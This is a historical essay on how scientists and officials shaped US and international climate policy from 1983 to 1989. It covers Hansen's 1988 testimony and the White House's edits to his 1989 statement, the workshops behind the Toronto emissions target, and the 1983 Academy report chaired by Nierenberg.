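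Hansen was partly responsible for the confusion. That morning he had asked his colleague David Rind why their model often produced extreme summer heat in the Midwest and Southeast. Rind suggested that the ocean off the East Coast warmed more slowly than the land, which might raise the air pressure there and send hot air north. Hansen mentioned this explanation to the senators. But his model divided the world into squares about 1,000 kilometres across and did not simulate changes in ocean currents, so it could not reliably explain the weather in one part of the United States. He later called the remark a mistake.

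Political scientists call a sudden event that draws public attention to a problem a focusing event. The 1988 drought was one, and it let television producers show dying crops and low rivers alongside a graph that few viewers would otherwise have watched. Hansen's testimony gave them what they took to be an explanation for the drought. The drought and the testimony together made a better story than either would have made alone.

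The best evidence about coverage is a 1993 study of American news by the social scientists Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee, which Lipsky quotes. They found that the hearing set off "a massive blaze of media coverage", visible on every indicator they used, and that Congress then gave more of its resources to warming and ozone, which had become a major federal issue by 1989. They credited Wirth with staging the testimony successfully, and noted that Hansen had testified three times before, usually attracting little notice.

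Such counts cannot separate the effects of the testimony and the drought, because journalists were covering both in the same weeks. The Toronto conference, which opened four days after the hearing, would have increased coverage too. The comparison with November 1987 is more helpful because the witness, the committee and much of the evidence were the same. It suggests that expertise and access to Congress were not enough to make the issue news.

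Heat alone also can't explain why reporters wrote about Hansen in particular, because the other five witnesses testified on the same hot day. They were Manabe, the ecologist George Woodwell, the atmospheric scientist Michael Oppenheimer, the economist Dan Dudek and the chemist Bill Moomaw.

### Why Hansen and not Manabe?

Manabe had been building climate models for longer than Hansen, and his group had supplied three of the five sets of results that Jule Charney's panel used in 1979. In 1987 he and his colleague Richard Wetherald published a study of how rising carbon dioxide would affect soil moisture, which was closer to the concerns of a farmer in a drought than most of what Hansen said. In 2021 Manabe shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on climate models.

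The microphones at the hearing were fixed to the table, so Hansen could not speak and change his charts at the same time. He asked Manabe, who was ten years older, to work the projector for him, and Manabe readily agreed. Manabe gave his own testimony later.

Hansen drew attention with a short claim about the present. Senators and reporters had often heard that the Earth would warm in the next century, but now a NASA scientist was telling them that it had already begun and giving a percentage. Wirth had put him first and told everyone to listen, and before Hansen spoke, Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas announced that his evidence should make headlines in every newspaper the next morning. Speaking ability is a poor explanation for the attention, because Hansen read his statement from handwritten sheets, found it hard to produce sensible sentences in television interviews and was soon passing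 requests on to Oppenheimer and Schneider, who enjoyed them.

Hansen's advantage depended on his willingness to say something that most experts would not. A witness who knew more might have been more hesitant. But Hansen's expertise also mattered. He had spent a decade assembling the temperature record behind his claim, and without that record a senator could have dismissed his 99 percent confidence as bluster.

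### Had he gone beyond the evidence?

Hansen knew that colleagues would object, because at a meeting at NASA headquarters that morning, Rasool had said that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew a scientist who was about to make that claim.

The angriest critic was Jerome Namias, a highly respected weather forecaster, who insisted that the drought had nothing to do with the greenhouse effect. Broecker telephoned from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences to say that Namias was "on the warpath" and to ask Hansen for a written clarification he could read aloud. Hansen refused, even though he guessed that the Academy was considering him for membership. He disagreed with Namias about whether warming had played any part in the drought, and he feared that if he admitted even a small error, newspapers would use it to cast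 doubt on everything else.

The decision not to issue a correction was a political judgement about a scientific question, and not an obviously good one. A correction might have weakened the publicity, but it would have told the public what Hansen believed about the drought.

Others thought the main claim was too strong. Even Schneider, who favoured action on climate, hesitated to say that human-made warming had already appeared. Hansen answered in his Frontline interview that he had gone past what scientists were "willing to say", but not really past what they believed. He thought scientific caution was reasonable in itself but dangerous when governments had little time to change their energy systems.

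Hansen's own statements give his critics some support. His written testimony said the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge". In 2007 he told Frontline that only in the new century had the changes become large and consistent enough to clearly exceed natural variation. The IPCC did not agree on a "discernible human influence" until 1995. Hansen was right that humans were warming the Earth, but in 1988 a careful scientist could have accepted his temperature record and still wanted more evidence about the cause.

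### How the forecasts turned out

The paper behind the testimony projected warming for fast, moderate and slow growth in greenhouse gases. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who debated Hansen in 1998, drew attention to the fast-growth projection, which greatly exceeded the warming that followed. The columnist Robert Novak later turned this into a claim that Hansen had overpredicted warming by 400 percent. Climate scientists rejected that claim in RealClimate's *Heat Rising at the Washington Post* (2006). Hansen had presented the fast case as one of several possibilities, and emissions did not follow it.

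The moderate projection is the fairer test, and it was also too high. Over the next three decades, it showed warming roughly 50 percent faster than the actual rate of about 0.2 °C per decade. Part of the error came from assuming that the air would contain more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than it did. The model was also rather sensitive, warming by 4.2 °C when carbon dioxide doubled, while Charney's group thought 3 °C most probable.

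This forecast was good for a coarse 1980s model, though not remarkably accurate. Hansen correctly predicted steady warming when many people still doubted there would be any. His simpler 1981 prediction, that warming would become noticeable around 2000, was more accurate.

Hansen could test his model again in 1991, when Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and spread a haze of particles through the upper atmosphere. His team quickly calculated how much the Earth would cool over the next couple of years. The prediction was accurate, and the American Institute of Physics regards it as particularly convincing evidence for climate models. Hansen pointed out that a brief eruption could not test how the climate responds over decades.

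### What the attention achieved

Within weeks of Hansen's testimony, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*. Wirth's bill called for a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2000 and, he recalled, had about eighteen co-sponsors. In August George Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" and to hold an international conference.

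*Witnessing Climate Change* (Rosenblum, 2020) calls Hansen's testimony "the turning point", which fairly describes its effect on American public attention but fits international policy much less well. Plans for the IPCC and Mostafa Tolba's campaign for a climate convention were both under way before Hansen spoke, so Wirth oversimplified when he told Frontline that a "direct line" ran from the hearing to the 1992 convention. Wirth's emissions target also did not become law.

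### The White House edits Hansen's testimony

Senator Al Gore invited Hansen to testify again on 8 May 1989. Hansen wanted to correct the impression that warming meant only heat and drought. He and his colleagues had found that it would worsen both drought and heavy rain, because a warmer surface dries out faster and warmer air carries more water vapour, which it can release in heavier storms.

On the Friday before the hearing, the Office of Management and Budget sent back his statement with three changes, which Hansen (2024) reproduces in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*:

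- A new paragraph said that his results were estimates from evolving computer models and that nobody should treat them as reliable predictions.
- A new sentence said that science did not know how much human activities had contributed to the forces changing the climate.
- Hansen had written that many policies to slow the growth of carbon dioxide already made economic and environmental sense for other reasons. The office changed this to say that any such policies should make sense for other reasons.

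Hansen had meant that governments could begin with measures that were worthwhile anyway, but the third change implied that they should take no others. The office also wrote its additions in the first person, as though Hansen believed them. When he tried to negotiate, the office agreed only to exclude chlorofluorocarbons from the sentence about human activities, since nobody could deny that people made these chemicals.

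Hansen cut out the altered passages, taped them into a handwritten note and faxed it to Gore's office. He suggested that Gore ask him about the first passage in public. Gore called him at home and arranged an interview with the *New York Times*, which ran the story on its front page on the morning of the hearing. "It distresses me that they put words in my mouth," Hansen told the paper, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gore Charges Censorship by White House*.

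The White House confirmed the edit and said it had wanted to avoid the appearance of disagreement within the administration, according to a passage quoted by All Our Yesterdays (2026). But officials did disagree about whether to support a climate convention. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, and James Baker, the secretary of state, favoured one, while John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, opposed it and had told American delegates to make no commitment at a meeting in Geneva later that month. Bush's spokesman said on the day of the hearing that the government was "not yet ready for a convention", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disputes Hinder Action on World Warming Trend*.

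The edit gave Gore a much stronger story than the testimony alone would have. Hansen believes it got the issue past Sununu to the president, though he is not a neutral judge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* argued that Hansen put too much confidence in computer projections, but that officials should not have invented opinions for him.

The hearing disappointed Hansen because reporters ignored his findings about storms and rain. He had also brought a Christmas tree bulb of about one watt to show how much extra heat greenhouse gases were adding to each square metre of the Earth's surface. He meant to show that the amount was large, but someone told him afterwards that most people probably saw a tiny bulb and wondered what the fuss was about.

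John Heinz, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, defended Hansen to Sununu, and a spokesman promised that the administration would not retaliate. But Hansen had had enough of publicity and returned to research for about fifteen years. He contributed data and occasional results to the IPCC but never took a leading part. He thought its reports mixed science with politics and had become too large for anyone to check properly.

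Hansen began speaking out again in the mid-2000s because he thought time was running out. After he warned in a 2005 lecture that the climate was close to a tipping point, NASA's public affairs staff told him to seek approval before giving talks or interviews. He took the story to the *New York Times* again, and NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, announced that the agency's scientists could say what they believed as long as they presented policy views as their own.

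## How did scientists in campaign groups and institutes shape the first emissions targets?

James Hansen went back to his research after 1989, but a few other scientists were already working on climate policy for a living. Michael Oppenheimer was at an American campaign group, while George Woodwell, Gordon Goodman and Jill Jäger worked at research institutes with an interest in policy. At two workshops in 1987, they and their colleagues proposed a limit on the rate of global warming and estimated how far emissions would have to fall to meet it.

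In June 1988 a large conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The idea of setting a target came from the workshops' calculations, but the 20 percent figure did not.

### From research to campaigning

Oppenheimer first read about the problem in 1969, in an article by the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald in the alumni magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He told the journal LA+ (2025) that he was a calm person but that "This scared me." The article did not immediately change his career. His CV (Oppenheimer, 2024) lists a doctorate in chemical physics, then work as an astrophysicist at Harvard from 1971 to 1981.

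During those years Oppenheimer decided that astrophysics cost governments a lot of money and mattered less to him than problems that harmed people. Acidified lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York drew him into environmental policy, according to a summary of *Oral history interview with Michael Oppenheimer* (2021). In 1981 he joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that employed scientists, and worked there on acid rain, ozone and climate for 21 years. Like Bert Bolin, he learned how to influence environmental policy partly by working on acid rain.

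Oppenheimer began to argue publicly about climate in 1983, when the National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency published conflicting reports within a day of each other. He wrote in the *New York Times* that there was no point in waiting to act. He thought the Academy's wish for another ten years of research was "ridiculous", since governments could at least make plans while scientists learned more.

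Woodwell, an ecologist, had sat on the Academy's committee. Oppenheimer says that Woodwell wanted firmer statements about what scientists already knew and thought it was time to consider policy, but that the chairman, William Nierenberg, had more influence over the wording. In 1985 Woodwell founded the Woods Hole Research Center in Massachusetts. He had been urging changes in energy policy since 1979, so the institute gave him a better base for promoting views he already held.

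Goodman had run the Beijer Institute in Stockholm since the late 1970s. Jäger was a climate researcher who had helped edit SCOPE 29, the study behind the 1985 Villach conference, and by 1988 she was working for Goodman's institute. Her recollections suggest that Villach persuaded her that policy could not wait.

In 1985 Oppenheimer and several other scientists drew up a five-year plan to get governments to take up the issue, with encouragement from the foundations that funded his work. They wanted a framework convention like the 1985 one on ozone. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer names Woodwell, Goodman, Jäger and the policy researcher William Clark as the other members of this "more activist group". He thinks the AGGG, the expert committee that followed Villach, perhaps helped them most by giving them "official auspices". They had the time and money to campaign for years, and unlike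 Hansen they did not need the White House to approve what they said.

### Goodman and the Brundtland report

The United Nations General Assembly created the World Commission on Environment and Development in 1983, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a Norwegian politician who was soon to be prime minister. The commission's 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, dealt with poverty, forests, energy and much else. Franz found that the report's account of climate change relied almost entirely on the conclusions of the 1985 Villach conference, which it cited and paraphrased over several paragraphs.

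Goodman had taken part in the Villach conference and was also one of the commission's special advisers on energy. Bolin, Jäger and Clark told Franz that Goodman had drafted the passages on climate. Franz did not find Oppenheimer, Woodwell, the conference's chairs or the main editors of SCOPE 29 in the commission's lists of witnesses and contributors. Some of them may have reached the commission indirectly, but Goodman seems to have been its only close link to the conference.

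This is an unusually clear case of one prepared person putting scientific findings into a political document. The Villach conference had received little publicity, but the Brundtland report went through six printings in 1987. When the commission presented the report to the General Assembly that year, climate change was a significant part of the discussion, and a speech by the Maldives' representative drew particular attention to the issue.

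The evidence for Goodman's authorship is what three colleagues remembered about ten years later, though they knew him well and their accounts agreed. Another adviser could have found the Villach conclusions, which WMO published in 1986, but someone who had not been at Villach would have had less reason to rely on them so heavily. Goodman was able to help because the commission had wanted his advice on energy.

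At the commission's public hearing in Ottawa in May 1986, the Canadian environment minister, Tom McMillan, offered to host an international conference on environmental change, with climate as one of its first subjects. This became the Toronto conference.

### The 1987 workshops

Goodman proposed the workshops at the AGGG's first meeting in July 1986, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund later agreed to pay for them. Oppenheimer and Woodwell joined him as organisers. Their steering committee included Bolin, Clark, Jäger, the AGGG's chairman Kenneth Hare, and officials from Canada, Ethiopia and UNEP.

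Fifty scientists and technical experts from eleven countries met in Villach from 28 September to 2 October 1987 to discuss how warming would affect different parts of the world. In November the steering committee took the results to Bellagio, in Italy, where fourteen others joined them. The fourteen included officials from the American, Dutch and New Zealand governments, the Swedish and German cabinet offices and the European Community, as well as members of campaign groups. The World Meteorological Organization published the conclusions in a 53-page report.

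Participants in the workshops first asked how much change forests and coasts could tolerate, and then how much carbon dioxide people could emit without exceeding that limit. Most earlier assessments had started with emissions and estimated the warming they would cause.

They first needed to know how fast the Earth was likely to warm. Jäger's summary, in the World Meteorological Organization's *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), gives three scenarios, in which temperatures rise by 0.06 °C, 0.3 °C and 0.8 °C per decade. The experts at Villach thought there was a 90 percent chance that the real rate would fall between the lowest and the highest. Forests in the middle latitudes would start to die back between 2000 and 2050 in the highest scenario, but would suffer no major effects before 2100 in the lowest.

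Forests are vulnerable because trees cannot move when the climate changes. A species migrates only when its seeds take root beyond its present range, and the young trees then need years to produce seeds of their own. If the climate gets 1 °C cooler for every 150 kilometres towards the pole, warming of 0.1 °C per decade would shift the climate that suits a species by about 15 kilometres each decade. Warming of 0.3 °C per decade would shift it by 45 kilometres, and 0.8 °C by 120 kilometres, which few trees could match.

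According to Franz, the limit of 0.1 °C per decade came from a group of scientists concerned about how fast particular tree species could migrate. The participants also proposed that the sea should rise by no more than 20 to 50 millimetres per decade. They based this on Dutch experience of coastal defence, which the engineer Pier Vellinga brought to the discussions.

They then converted the temperature limit into emissions. Their calculations assumed that governments would reduce chlorofluorocarbons by 2010, as the new ozone agreement required.

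- To keep warming to 0.2 °C per decade, the world would have to cut emissions of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide by 50 to 66 percent. The participants thought existing technology could achieve this.
- To keep it to 0.1 °C, the world would also have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 percent.

They suggested using energy more efficiently, switching to cleaner fuels or other energy sources, reversing deforestation and perhaps disposing of carbon dioxide in the deep ocean. But they concluded that staying within the lower limit would require large cuts in fossil fuel use.

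The final figure looks more precise than it was. Tree species migrate at different speeds, and the climate sensitivity was still uncertain by a factor of three. According to Jäger's summary, winters in the far north might warm 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the global average, so a limit of 0.1 °C per decade for the whole Earth could mean 0.25 °C per decade in the winters of some northern forests. The participants had good reason to worry about the speed of warming, but their evidence could not show that 0.1 °C was safe and 0.15 °C was not.

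Several participants told Franz that they had chosen targets to give governments a yardstick. An official could check a country's energy policy against a limit on emissions, but could not tell from the climate sensitivity alone whether the policy was good enough.

The group's activities also worried some officials. Oppenheimer reports that William Nitze of the State Department later told him these activities were a significant reason the United States supported the IPCC. However, American agencies had already agreed on an intergovernmental body in 1986, before either workshop took place.

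### The Toronto conference

The Toronto conference ran from 27 to 30 June 1988, starting four days after Hansen testified to the Senate. So many journalists came that the organisers had to add press rooms. Brundtland, by then prime minister of Norway, gave the keynote. Only 73 of the 341 delegates were physical scientists, while 138 were politicians, ambassadors, officials or policy and legal advisers, and 50 were environmental activists. About 60 percent of the delegates came from North America.

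The scientists from the workshops had several ways to influence the conference. Its planners had decided by February 1987 to use the workshops' results, months before the workshops took place. Howard Ferguson, the conference director, and James Bruce, who had chaired the 1985 Villach conference, both attended the Bellagio workshop. Jäger wrote the background paper, and the organisers brought the chairs of the working groups to Toronto early to brief them on it. Goodman, Jäger and Oppenheimer also sat on the eight-person committee that drafted the final statement.

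Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, Yves Fortier (1988), attached the statement to his *Letter dated 21 September 1988 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*. The statement describes changes to the atmosphere as an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences could be "second only to a global nuclear war". The delegates asked for a framework convention ready for governments to consider in 1992, and for a fund financed partly by a levy on fossil fuels in industrialised countries.

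They also asked the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 percent from their 1988 level by 2005, as an "initial global goal", with industrialised countries taking the lead. Just before this, the statement says that stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would require a cut of more than 50 percent, so the drafters knew that 20 percent was too little.

### Where did 20 percent come from?

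Participants disagreed about where the figure came from. According to Franz, the campaigner Stewart Boyle and Bill Moomaw, the chemist who had testified alongside Hansen that month, said that campaign groups had in effect hijacked the conference and imposed the figure. Others thought it was a compromise between the politically impossible cut of about 60 percent that the scientists' analysis implied and some countries' preference for doing almost nothing.

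Others credited the target to the conference's working group on energy. Its chairs included José Goldemberg, a Brazilian physicist who favoured efficiency and renewable energy, and its rapporteurs included Wolf Häfele, a German advocate of nuclear power. Agrawala also traces the target to a small group of energy experts.

The conference proceedings support this account best. The energy group recommended a 10 percent cut through greater efficiency and another 10 percent through changes in energy supply, both by 2005, and the final statement divides the 20 percent in the same way. Franz says the group calculated what each measure could achieve. But in its own report, the group described both figures only as "challenging" targets and asked for a detailed study of what each would involve. The experts probably had a rough sense of what was possible and chose round numbers.

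The campaigners may still have helped set the target. The energy group's roughly forty members included an "S. Boyle", presumably Stewart Boyle, and Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American policy institute. A campaigner who pressed for a target in this group could later remember it as a victory for the campaign groups, while an energy expert in the group remembered it as a technical recommendation. Franz thinks the figure probably came from some combination of the two.

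None of these accounts derives the 20 percent figure from the speed at which trees migrate. The energy group considered what the world might manage by 2005, whereas participants in the workshops had asked what forests could survive. The scientists' main contribution was the idea that a conference should set a numerical target and a date at all.

Few campaign groups had made climate change a priority before the Toronto conference. Oppenheimer and Mintzer had attended the earlier meetings more as scientists than as representatives of their organisations. The subject was also awkward for groups that opposed nuclear power, which the Toronto statement suggested governments should reconsider. But campaigners who met in Toronto began planning what became the Climate Action Network, an international alliance. They were still using the 20 percent target as a benchmark in the late 1990s.

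### Should scientists say how much warming is tolerable?

Agrawala objected to the workshops' limit for two reasons. In 1997 he still doubted that scientists could set a threshold for ecosystems and societies in general, though he accepted that particular ecosystems may have one. He also argued that calling one rate of warming "tolerable" and a faster one "dangerous" is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make.

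In his 1988 Senate testimony, Stephen Schneider had already suggested how a scientist could deal with the problem of values. He said he preferred early action, but made clear that this was a value judgment: "In my value system, I believe in insurance." Senators could then accept his account of the climate and still disagree with his preference.

The workshops' limit was harder to separate into science and values in this way, because 0.1 °C per decade sounds like a measurement. But the participants could have said that governments who wanted forests to keep up with the changing climate should hold warming to about that rate. Biologists could then have argued about the rate, and governments about how much the forests were worth. That wording would largely have answered Agrawala's objection about values, though not his doubts about the evidence.

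Agrawala is right that expertise in trees or clouds does not entitle anyone to decide what risks the world should accept. But scientists can still have an opinion on the matter, and officials from several governments took part at Bellagio. The Toronto target was in some ways easier to defend, because it was more obviously a political choice and the statement also gave the larger figure based on the science.

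Oppenheimer now describes such limits much as Agrawala did. He told LA+ that no scientific law requires the world to stop at 1.5 °C of warming and that "There is no threshold to danger". Damage gets worse as the world warms, and increases faster somewhere around 1.5 or 2 °C. In his account, the 2 °C limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement reflected the risk to ice sheets and coral reefs, but also what it would cost to stop there and whether countries could do it. Developing countries then obtained the 1.5 °C goal in return for giving up their claim to financial compensation for climate damage.

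### A treaty without much public support

Oppenheimer's group got its framework convention in 1992, two years later than planned. Emissions targets also lasted, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol made them binding for developed countries. But Oppenheimer thinks he and his colleagues neglected political work in the United States, which he now calls "the big lacuna," though he doubts that a clear strategy was possible so early. In the mid-1980s, people told him he must be joking to want a treaty on a subject nobody had heard of, especially one that would mean tearing apart the fossil fuel industry.

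*Whatever Works* (2021) argues that countries rarely make a strong agreement before they are concerned about the problem. Important governments need enough support at home before they will accept serious costs or punish countries that break the rules. The United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001.

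## Did the people who knew most about climate have the most influence?

The people who knew most about climate did not reliably have the most influence. A nuclear physicist chaired the Academy's cautious 1983 report on carbon dioxide. Six years later, people in the White House read three senior physicists' theory that the sun was causing most of the warming, though none of the three did climate research. Charles David Keeling knew more than anyone about the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but he influenced governments mostly through other people's reports. Al Gore, who was not a scientist, helped bring the subject to Congress, and Crispin Tickell, a British diplomat, helped bring it to a prime minister.

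All of these people relied on specialists' findings, even when they disputed them. But the specialists disagreed about what governments should do, so knowing the most about climate did not settle whose advice was best.

### William Nierenberg and the 1983 report

Congress ordered the report in the Energy Security Act of 1980, which also created a corporation to produce synthetic fuels. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut worried about the carbon dioxide these fuels would release. The act therefore gave the National Academy of Sciences three years to study the effects of rising carbon dioxide, including the economic and social ones. The Academy's Climate Research Board chose William Nierenberg to chair the committee.

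Nierenberg had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and then taught physics at Berkeley. He ran NATO's scientific programme for two years in the early 1960s. In 1965 he became director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where Keeling worked. He had advised Presidents Ford and Carter and co-wrote the 1979 JASON study of carbon dioxide. He therefore knew something about climate, but he had much more standing and organising experience than expertise in it.

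The committee divided the work by speciality:

| Subject | Main authors | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Future emissions | William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe, economists | Carbon dioxide would probably reach 600 parts per million around 2070 |
| Carbon cycle | Roger Revelle, George Woodwell and two others | Forests and soils were releasing about 2 billion tonnes of carbon a year |
| Climate sensitivity | Joseph Smagorinsky | 1.5 to 4.5 °C, as in 1979 |
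| Signs of warming | A group under Gunter Weller | No change yet that scientists could attribute to carbon dioxide |
| Farming | Paul Waggoner | Little harm to American crops in the foreseeable future, except perhaps from a shortage of irrigation water |
| Sea level | Revelle | A rise of about 70 centimetres in a century |
| Society and policy | Thomas Schelling, an economist | Forecasts were very uncertain, and the world might have quite different problems by then |

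Several of these findings made the problem look more distant than before. Many forecasters had assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing by 4.3 percent a year, which would double carbon dioxide by about 2035. Nordhaus and Yohe explained in the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate* (1983) that considering only the best guess would "limit one's options", so they assigned low, medium and high values to factors such as population growth, economic growth and the ease of replacing fossil fuels. They then ran many combinations to estimate how likely each outcome was.

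Weller's group tried to estimate the climate sensitivity from the warming that had already happened. The answer depended on how much carbon dioxide the air had contained before industrialisation, which nobody knew exactly. By 1983 it contained about 340 parts per million. If the starting level was 300, the increase so far was equivalent in its heating effect to

log₂(340 / 300) ≈ 0.18 of a doubling.

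If the starting CO2 level was 265 ppm, as one committee member thought possible, the increase was equivalent to about 0.36 of a doubling. That would have caused about twice as much heating as a rise from 300 ppm, so the same warming would imply half the sensitivity. The group concluded that the sensitivity must be below about 3 °C if the starting level was well under 300 ppm and nothing else had affected the temperature. The second condition was weak because pollution particles were also cooling the Northern Hemisphere.

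Smagorinsky had less to add. In 1982 he had led a second look at Jule Charney's estimate, and his panel had found no reason to change Charney's range but had not been able to narrow it. In *Effects on Climate*, his chapter of the 1983 report, he called this result "both reassuring and disappointing".

Individual authors were responsible for their own chapters, and the committee did not endorse the details. The committee took responsibility only for a 90-page synthesis, which a staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote with some editing by Nierenberg. In the synthesis, the members had to judge how serious the problem was overall and what to do about it, which the scientific chapters had not attempted. They wrote that they were "deeply concerned" and that people might "get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". But they recommended more research, including on alternative fuels, and no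 early change in energy policy.

### Why the committee preferred research

Most of the members had reached this view before they wrote the report. In the spring of 1980 Schelling had led a smaller Academy group that included Nierenberg, Revelle, Woodwell and Smagorinsky. They told the Academy that they did not know enough to answer most of the policy questions, but added, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." In March 1982 the full committee agreed that talk of reducing emissions was premature. By the time the committee finished its report, the synthetic fuels programme that had prompted the study had collapsed, which removed the most obvious policy to oppose.

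Waiting to learn more was reasonable for some questions. Within two decades, scientists could detect the warming and understood its causes much better. But waiting was unlikely to narrow the range for climate sensitivity, as Smagorinsky's own chapter should have suggested, since three years of further work had left it unchanged. Waiting also did lasting harm, as the Academy itself had warned in 1977.

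The report came out in October 1983 and got a good reception. The Academy held a dinner in Washington, and the *New York Times* printed the executive summary almost word for word. In November, John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, joked to Nierenberg that there was "no interesting hate mail".

The EPA had published a report the same week. Its staff expected about 2 °C of warming by 2040 and 5 °C by 2100, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Greenhouse effect' poses serious problem, EPA says*. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called this "unnecessarily alarmist" (*Swifter Warming of Globe Foreseen*, a 1986 news story). Smagorinsky told an audience in Ohio that the agency had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers".

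Yet the two groups gave similar advice. The EPA's staff calculated that even a worldwide ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would only lower the warming expected by 2100 from 5 °C to 3.5 °C. They thought such a ban was politically and economically impossible, and recommended research on how to adapt. The administration could therefore have cited either report as a reason not to restrict fossil fuels, but the Academy's was much more comfortable to cite.

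### Did Nierenberg soften the report?

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that scientists were moving towards a consensus for action by 1980, and that Nierenberg had used the synthesis to play down the physical scientists' worries and promote the economists' more relaxed view. They thought he believed people would easily adapt, and suggested that his conservative politics and his work for Reagan's transition team had played a part.

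Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, replied with evidence from the committee's minutes and letters. The authors were William Nierenberg's son Nicolas, his daughter Victoria and her husband Walter, a biologist. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but much of their evidence is hard to dismiss:

- The Academy first asked Nierenberg to lead its work on carbon dioxide in 1979 and appointed him to chair the committee in September 1980, before Reagan's election.
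- Congress had asked for a study of economic and social effects, so Nierenberg did not need a political motive to include economists.
- The synthesis suggested that the climate sensitivity was probably in the lower part of the range. Oreskes and her colleagues thought Nierenberg had added this without evidence, but it came from Weller's group.
- Neither Charney's group nor the JASON physicists had called for limits on emissions in 1979. The JASON report had said it was too early for "far-reaching actions".

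The minutes also show that the physical scientists were less alarmed than Oreskes and her colleagues suggest. In 1982 Revelle told the Climate Research Board that the effects of carbon dioxide on rain-fed farming were "likely to be beneficial". He worried more about extreme weather, which the models handled badly. A workshop he led concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years.

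The reviewers' comments give some support to both sides. More than twenty people reviewed the draft, and most found it balanced. But the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who wanted the committee to recommend nuclear power, thought it conveyed "an impression of 'let's cool it'". Another reviewer complained that the authors had missed a chance to calm people down. Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that the reviewers read or the committee's replies to them, so nobody can tell how much the synthesis changed in response.

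In his blog post *Our Peer Reviewed Paper is Published* (2010), Nicolas Nierenberg said that the reply "completely refutes" the earlier article. The reply does refute most of the case against his father's motives, but it is less convincing about whether everyone on the committee was happy with the report's tone. The claim of no major dissents comes from William Nierenberg's own preface, and Perry, who confirmed it in 2007, had helped produce the report. Woodwell had urged early changes in the use of fossil fuels in 1979, but the synthesis he endorsed recommended none, so he may have signed a report he would have written differently.

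Woodwell, the member keenest on early action, was also wrong about an important point in his own field. He estimated that deforestation was causing forests and soils to release between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year. His colleagues objected that this was hard to fit with measurements of the air. If fossil fuels were adding 5 billion tonnes a year and 60 percent of that stayed in the air, the oceans would have to absorb the other 2 billion. Another 4.7 billion from forests would raise that to 6.7 billion, more than anyone's calculations allowed. The committee compromised on an estimated release of 2 billion tonnes, and later studies found that land was absorbing more carbon than it released. If officials had simply followed the scientist who was most worried, they would have had a better policy on fossil fuels, but they would have understood the carbon cycle less accurately.

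Nierenberg wrote in the preface that no individual could be an expert on the whole problem. He was right, and this gave a lot of influence to whoever made the overall judgement. Revelle knew about oceans and Schelling about bargaining between countries, but neither could work out from his speciality alone how long it was safe to wait.

### The Marshall Institute and John Sununu

In 1984 William Nierenberg, Robert Jastrow and Frederick Seitz founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a small Washington think tank. They wanted to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Seitz was an expert on the physics of solids and a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Jastrow was an astrophysicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute and run it until 1981, when Hansen succeeded him.

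In 1989 the three of them published a short report on global warming. They pointed out that much of the warming since the 1880s had come before 1940, while people were still burning relatively little coal and oil. For about thirty years after that, emissions grew quickly but temperatures stopped rising, and in the Northern Hemisphere they fell. The three argued that changes in the sun fitted this pattern better than carbon dioxide did, and that the sun might well weaken in the next century, which would offset some of the greenhouse warming.

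The pattern was real, and climate scientists could not fully explain it in 1989. But satellites had measured only small changes in sunlight, so the physicists' explanation required the climate to be very sensitive to the sun and much less sensitive to carbon dioxide. Later evidence counted against it. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Introduction and Summary* (2026), industrial pollution had contributed to the mid-century cooling. In the 1990s solar activity fell sharply while temperatures kept rising. Measurements throughout the oceans then showed the pattern of warming expected from greenhouse gases, not the one expected from the sun.

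There is fairly good evidence that the report reached the White House. Oreskes and Conway write in *Merchants of Doubt* that Nierenberg briefed officials there. In November 1989 *Science* quoted one official who said everyone had read the report and took it seriously. It also quoted a critic who compared John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, to someone holding up a cross to keep off a vampire. Sununu had a doctorate in mechanical engineering and distrusted climate models, so he was an unusually receptive reader. Oreskes (2015) returned to the subject in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, an essay on "the political uses of scientific dissent".

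It is harder to show that the report changed anyone's mind. Sununu was already resisting a climate convention in May 1989. Bush's advisers also worried about the cost of emissions targets, and the physicists' theory did not affect that objection. The physicists probably gave Sununu better arguments for a position he already held. Those arguments still helped him because he had to persuade colleagues such as William Reilly of the EPA, who could cite nearly the whole field of climate science.

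### Why officials listened to physicists

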